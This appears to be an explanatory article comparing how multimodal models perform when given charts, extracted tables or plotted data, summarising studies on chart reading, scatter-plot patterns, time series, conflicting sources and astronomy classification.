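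On ChartBench, ChartAgent's tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54.5% to 71.4%. All of the gain came from charts without printed values, where accuracy rose from 36.2% to 60.8%. On charts with printed values it stayed at 94.3%, as expected if GPT-4o was still answering those questions directly. If GPT-4o scored 100% from the gold tables of the charts without printed values, ChartAgent would have closed 39% of the gap on those charts. GPT-4o would probably score lower than that, which would make the gap smaller and the share closed higher.

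The gains depended on whether the tools suited the chart:

| Chart without printed values | GPT-4o | ChartAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stacked bars | 10% | 82% |
| Vertical stacked bars | 12% | 76% |
| Ring chart | 32% | 94% |
| Several lines | 37% | 63% |
| Single line | 75% | 81% |
| 3D stacked bars | 6% | 6% |

Software can easily measure stacked bars and rings once it has found their edges, although they are hard to judge by eye. The tools gave no improvement on 3D bars. The improvement on unlabelled charts was much smaller on a second benchmark, ChartX, from 39.4% to 44.2%.

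The benefit in ChartAgent came from tools designed for axes, legends and bars. General image tools such as cropping and zooming barely helped. The loop of repeated steps doesn't explain the result either, because an agent with the same loop and no tools scored 32.6 points lower than ChartAgent.

ChartAgent measures only what a question requires and can fall back on the image, so it is not strictly a chart-to-table pipeline. But it improves the step that limits such pipelines on unlabelled charts by measuring values that a model would otherwise misread. The two-call method instead helps a model use values it can already read.

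### Does conversion still help reasoning models?

Most of these results come from models that are small, old or not allowed to write out any working before answering. A current reasoning model can extract the values itself as it works. *ChartAB* (2025) describes a case where OpenAI's o4-mini had to compare the colours in two charts. Without being told to, it listed the colours in each chart and then compared the lists. GPT-4o compared the charts directly and was less accurate. This is a single case, but it shows a model carrying out both steps of a pipeline in one reply.

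A separate conversion step may help little when reasoning has already closed most of the gap between tables and plots, as it did for GPT-6 Luna on spectra. Even a pipeline that closed the rest of that gap would hardly change the model's score.

Precise measurement is more likely to remain useful. On a separate set of charts, ChartAgent scored 10.5 points higher than GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, even though ChartAgent ran on the older GPT-4o. This suggests reasoning alone had not made up for imprecise reading. But GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, and the two systems differ in model as well as method.

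No published study seems to have tested the newest models on unlabelled charts in all three conditions that the formula requires: from the image, from a table the model extracted itself, and from the gold table. The model would need the same reasoning budget in each condition. Otherwise, the pipeline could appear to close the gap only because it allowed the model more reasoning.

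## When is the chart the better input?

A table can only answer questions about what someone recorded in it. When Masry and colleagues sorted 300 randomly chosen human-written questions from ChartQA, 44% referred to a visual feature of the chart:

| Type of question | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value | The percentage of men who think Valentine's Day is overrated | 13.0% |
| Visual | The value of the rightmost light blue bar | 10.7% |
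| Compositional (two or more operations) | The number of years in which poverty was above 11% | 43.0% |
| Visual and compositional | The opinion that differs most between the second and third age groups from the left | 33.3% |

Most of these references were to colour ("orange line") or length ("tallest bar"), followed by size and position.

A data table would be inadequate for fewer than 44% of the questions, because it preserves some of the visual information they refer to. The tallest bar is the one with the largest value, and the second group from the left is the second row if the table keeps the chart's order. Colour is harder to recover because few data tables record it. The sample is also a poor guide to how often people ordinarily ask about visual features, since Masry and colleagues told the question writers to focus on visual and compositional questions.

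In their DePlot work, Liu and colleagues describe a question that two language models had to answer from the same extracted table. The question was whether the average of the "identity theft" bars is greater than the highest grey bar, and the correct answer is yes. The table listed the three identity theft values, 66, 17 and 16, but no bar colours.

FlanPaLM, reasoning in words, correctly calculated the average as 33. It then took 26 as the highest grey value and answered yes. The 26 belonged to a light blue bar, so the answer was right only because that bar, like the highest grey one, was below 33. Codex, writing a program, took 79 as the highest grey value and answered no. It also used 66 instead of the average of the three bars, but correcting this would not have changed its answer, because 79 is also above 33.

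FlanPaLM's answer counts as correct, so accuracy scores on yes-or-no questions can hide how often a table lacks what the question needs. The older chart model MatCha had the image and also answered no, so having the image did not guarantee success either. Liu and colleagues planned to add visual attributes to DePlot's output, which would solve the problem for any attribute DePlot was trained to record.

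Extracted text can lower accuracy even when the model still has the image. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, images of 16 pages from a long document and asked the same question with and without text extracted from those pages. The extracted text raised accuracy by 8.5 points when the evidence was ordinary text (a net gain of 11 questions out of 129), but lowered it by 4.6 points when the evidence was a chart or other figure (a net loss of 13 out of 285).

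The loss on charts is small, but the 13.1-point difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 21.5 points). Xia and colleagues attribute the loss to text that is relevant but lacks the chart's structure. In a separate test, adding text from an unrelated document made no clear difference, so extra length alone may be harmless. But that test used questions about text, and models might react differently to questions about charts.

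A flat transcript can leave out information that a data table contains. For the four-bar chart, it would contain the letters A to D and the axis numbers from 0 to 80, but not the values 52 and 48. Even on a chart with printed values, it might list all the names and then all the numbers, without showing which belong together. The study therefore gives a reason to avoid adding raw extracted text to a prompt, but no reason to think that a gold table would do harm.

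### Patterns across many points

The gold table of a scatter plot contains every coordinate, but models can still find the arrangement of the points much easier to recognise in the plot. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe the trends, patterns or other notable features of synthetic datasets.

There were three kinds of data. Some datasets had two to five separate clusters, some followed a parabola that rose and then fell, and some followed a straight line with one outlier. Each kind had four levels of difficulty with 100 datasets per level. Both models saw each dataset in five conditions, for a total of 3 × 4 × 100 × 5 × 2 = 12,000 trials:

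- the numbers alone
- the numbers with a blank image
- the numbers with a wrong plot
- the numbers with the correct plot
- the correct plot alone

The blank image tested whether having any picture changed the answers, and the wrong plot tested whether the picture's contents mattered. A wrong plot showed one large cluster instead of several, a straight line instead of a parabola, or the data with the outlier moved to fit the other points.

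The correct plot helped on all three tasks, while the blank image did not. With four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as likely to give the right count with the correct plot, and Claude at least 1.7 times. With only two clusters, the plot made little difference. The correct plot also made Claude's mistakes smaller. When Claude miscounted five clusters, it was off by more than one 51% of the time with the numbers alone, but only 8% of the time with the correct plot.

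This is probably because a scatter plot puts similar points next to each other. Two points that are close together on the plot can be a hundred rows apart in a list, and 120 points form 7,140 pairs that a reader might have to compare. Models given only numbers often calculated summary statistics instead, such as the mean and range, which can miss a pattern. For example, if x runs from 1 to 5 and y is 1, 4, 5, 4, 1, the correlation is zero even though the points form an arch.

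Li and colleagues also put the numbers at a disadvantage by shuffling the rows. If the rows were sorted by x, the parabola would appear as a column of values that rises and then falls. Sorting would help less with clusters, which depend on both coordinates. The results therefore show that a plot works better than an unordered list, but its advantage over a well-organised table is probably smaller.

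Adding the numbers to a correct plot sometimes made the answers worse. On parabolas with only five points past the peak, Claude succeeded 3.7 times as often with the plot alone as with both the plot and the numbers. GPT-4.1 also did slightly better with the plot alone on the hardest parabolas. With a plot alone, both models wrote short answers about its most obvious features. When given numbers, they turned more to statistics, and without an accurate plot GPT-4.1 often copied out the whole dataset before analysing it.

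Some of this loss may reflect vocabulary. A description of a parabola counted as correct only if it included a word such as "quadratic", "parabolic" or "concave", so a model that called the trend "curved" or "nonlinear" was marked wrong. A plot can also suggest the wrong curve. When the data had just three points past the peak, Claude used terms such as "logarithmic" or "sigmoid" in 91% of its answers with the correct plot and in 25% with only the numbers.

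On outliers, the model did about as well with the plot and numbers together as with the plot alone, or better. An outlier is easy to see in a plot, but the model also has to identify the particular point, and the numbers give its exact coordinates.

### Long series of measurements

In time series, the number of values is itself an obstacle. Daswani, Bellaiche and colleagues (2024), in *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models*, compared plots with numbers typed as text for four models from OpenAI and Google. Plots did better in 38 of 42 comparisons. The table gives the median advantage of the plot in percentage points of accuracy, or of F1 for the last two tasks:

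| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Name the type of curve | +46 | +4 |
| Tell whether two lines rise and fall together | +17 | +33 |
| Match a curve to its derivative | 0 | −2 |
| Match a parabola to its derivative | −17 | +17 |
| Detect a fall from motion sensors, with ten examples | +50 | +40 |
| Judge a trend in 30 days of exercise | – | +7 |

A derivative gives the slope of a curve at each point. To match a parabola to its derivative, a model has to choose among four straight lines by their direction and steepness, so magnitudes matter as well as shape. GPT-4o did better with numbers on this task, but the other three models did better with plots, so it is only weak evidence that numbers are better for magnitudes.

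The exercise task had the shortest data series, with one value for each of 30 days. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better from a bar chart and Gemini 1.5 Flash slightly better from a table. Daswani and colleagues had expected little benefit from plotting so few values.

In fall detection, by contrast, each 15-second recording has six signals measured 128 times a second, which comes to 11,520 numbers. Ten worked examples plus the recording in question would contain more than 120,000 numbers, so Daswani and colleagues had to thin out the data to fit GPT-4o's input limit. Some of the plot's 50-point advantage may therefore come from detail missing from the text. Plots were also cheaper in a related test with five examples, where the input for one question cost about $0.03 as plots and $0.32 as text, at 2024 prices.

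*KairosVL* reports that models given a long series as text often copied out large parts of it while reasoning, sometimes until they reached the maximum reply length. A plot of 5,400 × 1,800 pixels took only about 1,500 tokens.

A plot loses its advantage over the numbers if its resolution is too low. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, GPT-4o answered 44.2% of questions about heart recordings correctly from plots at 100 dots per inch, 41.6% at 50 and 31.0% at 25. It answered 40.1% correctly from the numbers, more than from the plots at 25 dots per inch.

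### Models that can run code

A model that can run code does not need to read thousands of numbers itself. It can compute an exact average, run a clustering program or draw a plot. But it has to decide which of these to do, and it may not look carefully at the plot it draws.

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with data analysis tools, on records of daily steps and body mass index for 1,786 invented people. The averages look ordinary, but a scatter plot of the points forms a picture of a gorilla. Both models reported averages, spreads and correlations but missed the picture. When the tester uploaded the plot as an image, GPT-4o described an "artistic pattern" and Claude noticed artificial curves and bands, but neither recognised a gorilla. The test used one conversation per model, and the models may not have received the plots they made earlier as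 images.

Models can also describe what they expect a plot to show instead of what it shows. For the bluffbench test in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) secretly altered well-known datasets and asked models to plot them. In one altered dataset, cars with more horsepower appeared to use less fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described the usual relationship, even though the plot showed the opposite.

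In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026), models read the plots with 85 to 100% accuracy when neutral column names such as x and y gave them no expectations about the data. When the models did have expectations, putting the pattern into words did not solve the problem. A second copy of the model, told to ignore the axis labels, described the plots fairly accurately, but the main model usually doubted or ignored the description.

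Newer models have mostly overcome this. In *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, Couch and Altman (2026) report that the best score on the altered datasets rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for Claude Fable 5. Most of Fable's failures came when a safety filter passed the request to an older model.

Subtler patterns remain difficult. In July 2026, the data analysis software company Posit (2026) released bluffbench2, a benchmark in which an agent draws a plot containing a small sign of bad data, such as a few points that lie exactly on a line because someone filled in missing values from a formula. An agent earns full credit for mentioning the problem unprompted and half credit for mentioning it when asked what it sees. The top score was 16%, shared by Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

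Models usually reported more obvious versions of the same problems, so Posit attributes the low scores to limited vision rather than a reluctance to mention errors. Agents did worse when they added a fitted line to the plot, which can obscure the points. For some of these problems, the table may be the better input. A stuck sensor, for instance, repeats the same number, which a short program could detect. The test does not compare the two approaches.

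### When the model receives both

In the tests of scientific claims by Ho and colleagues, every model did better with the chart and table together than with the chart alone. But adding charts does not help with every task. In *Seeing Is Not Deciding*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to make decisions as the head of a company, and gave them a written report either alone or with charts of the company's finances, growth and operations.

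On a scale from 0 to 1, the charts raised the average score for forecasting risks from 0.46 to 0.70 and for justifying decisions to a board from 0.56 to 0.73. But all nine models did worse with the charts when dividing a budget within fixed limits, and the average fell from 0.66 to 0.59. Each of the three kinds of chart improved budget scores when used alone, but using all three together lowered them.

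These results do not isolate the effect of format, because the charts contained trends that the report left out. Parts of the scoring also reward visual evidence, which a model with only the report can hardly provide. The budget result is harder to explain this way, since the models had more information and still broke more numerical limits.

Disagreement between the two formats is a more serious problem. In the wrong-plot trials by Li and colleagues, the prompt included the correct numbers, so the mismatch was detectable. Yet the two models mentioned a discrepancy only 7 times in the 800 cluster trials with a wrong plot. The wrong plot showed one cluster and the data had up to five, but the models tended to answer two, which suggests that both inputs affected the answer.

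For the parabolas, adding a plot that wrongly showed a straight line reduced correct descriptions to less than half the number in any other condition. Wrong text also misled models in the ChartQA experiments by Wang and colleagues, so a second format is not a reliable check on the first.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 are old models, and newer ones may be better at noticing such conflicts. While developing bluffbench2, Posit had models transform a dataset, then showed them a plot of the original relationship. The models reliably pointed out that the plot did not reflect the transformation. This conflict was unusually obvious, because the models had just made the change themselves.

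*Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) studied how models respond when one of two conflicting sources becomes hard to read. The researchers paired 229 ChartQA charts with written reports that supported a different answer to the same question. The prompt told the models that the sources conflicted and that neither had priority. The researchers either degraded the chart with blur and noise or corrupted characters in the report, leaving the other source clean.

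They measured a model's preference by the probability it gave to each answer:

preference for the report = average log-probability per token of the report's answer − average log-probability per token of the chart's answer

All six open models' preferences shifted more when the chart was hard to read than when the report was. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the worst damage to the chart moved the median preference by 3.24 towards the report, while the worst damage to the report moved it by 1.78 towards the chart. For answers one token long, these shifts multiply the odds by about 26 and 6, respectively. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern in their written answers.

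The result held when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the different amounts by which blurring the image and corrupting the text lowered accuracy. It also held when they replaced the chart with a picture of its table, so the effect did not require bars and axes. When the models were given one arithmetic problem as an image and a different one as text, five of the six showed the opposite pattern, so models evidently do not always rely more on the same format.

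The written reports gave the relevant value directly, while a chart may require the model to find and interpret a mark. That could make the report easier to rely on. The study also does not test whether models notice a conflict on their own, because the conflict was mentioned in the prompt.

### Exact values from tables, shape from plots

As a rough rule, the evidence favours a table when the answer depends on particular values and a chart when it depends on the arrangement of many points. With time series, for example, GPT-5 did calculations better from numbers and recognised patterns better from charts.

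Astronomy provides the clearest exception. In *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify objects from two kinds of data. A light curve records an object's brightness over time, and a spectral energy distribution shows how much energy it gives off at different wavelengths. The models received each as a plot or as a table of the same measurements.

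| Input | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curve, plot | 61.3% | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Light curve, table | 74.6% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| Light curve, table with times shuffled | 68.3% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Energy distribution, plot | 57.7% | 38.1% | 35.1% |
| Energy distribution, table | 51.8% | 57.7% | 25.6% |

All three models classified light curves 13 to 23 points better from the table than from the chart, even though the task sounds like a question about shape. This seems to be because telescopes observe these objects only occasionally. If a star pulses several times between observations, the plotted points look like random scatter even though the star is regular. The models still did better with tables whose times had been shuffled than with the plots, so they must have used more than the order of the measurements. They may have relied on the range of brightness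 in each colour of light.

The energy distributions are weaker evidence for either format. Half of the 168 objects were ordinary galaxies, so a model that always answered "ordinary galaxy" would score 50%. Claude scored below 50% with both formats, and GPT-5.2 scored below 50% with the plots. Only Gemini scored above 50% with both, and it classified only about 10 more objects correctly from the plots than from the data.

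The rule also matters less when there are few values, when the chart prints them, or when a question needs only a rough comparison.

Some systems use the chart for overall patterns and the data for exact values. *LLaTiSA* (2026) gives a model two images of a time series, a plot for its overall shape and a table for checking individual points. The agent in *Beyond Pixels* (2026) looks at a plot to find patterns, zooms in on parts of it, and retrieves exact values from the underlying data instead of estimating them from the picture. This retrieval isn't possible for someone who has only a published chart image.
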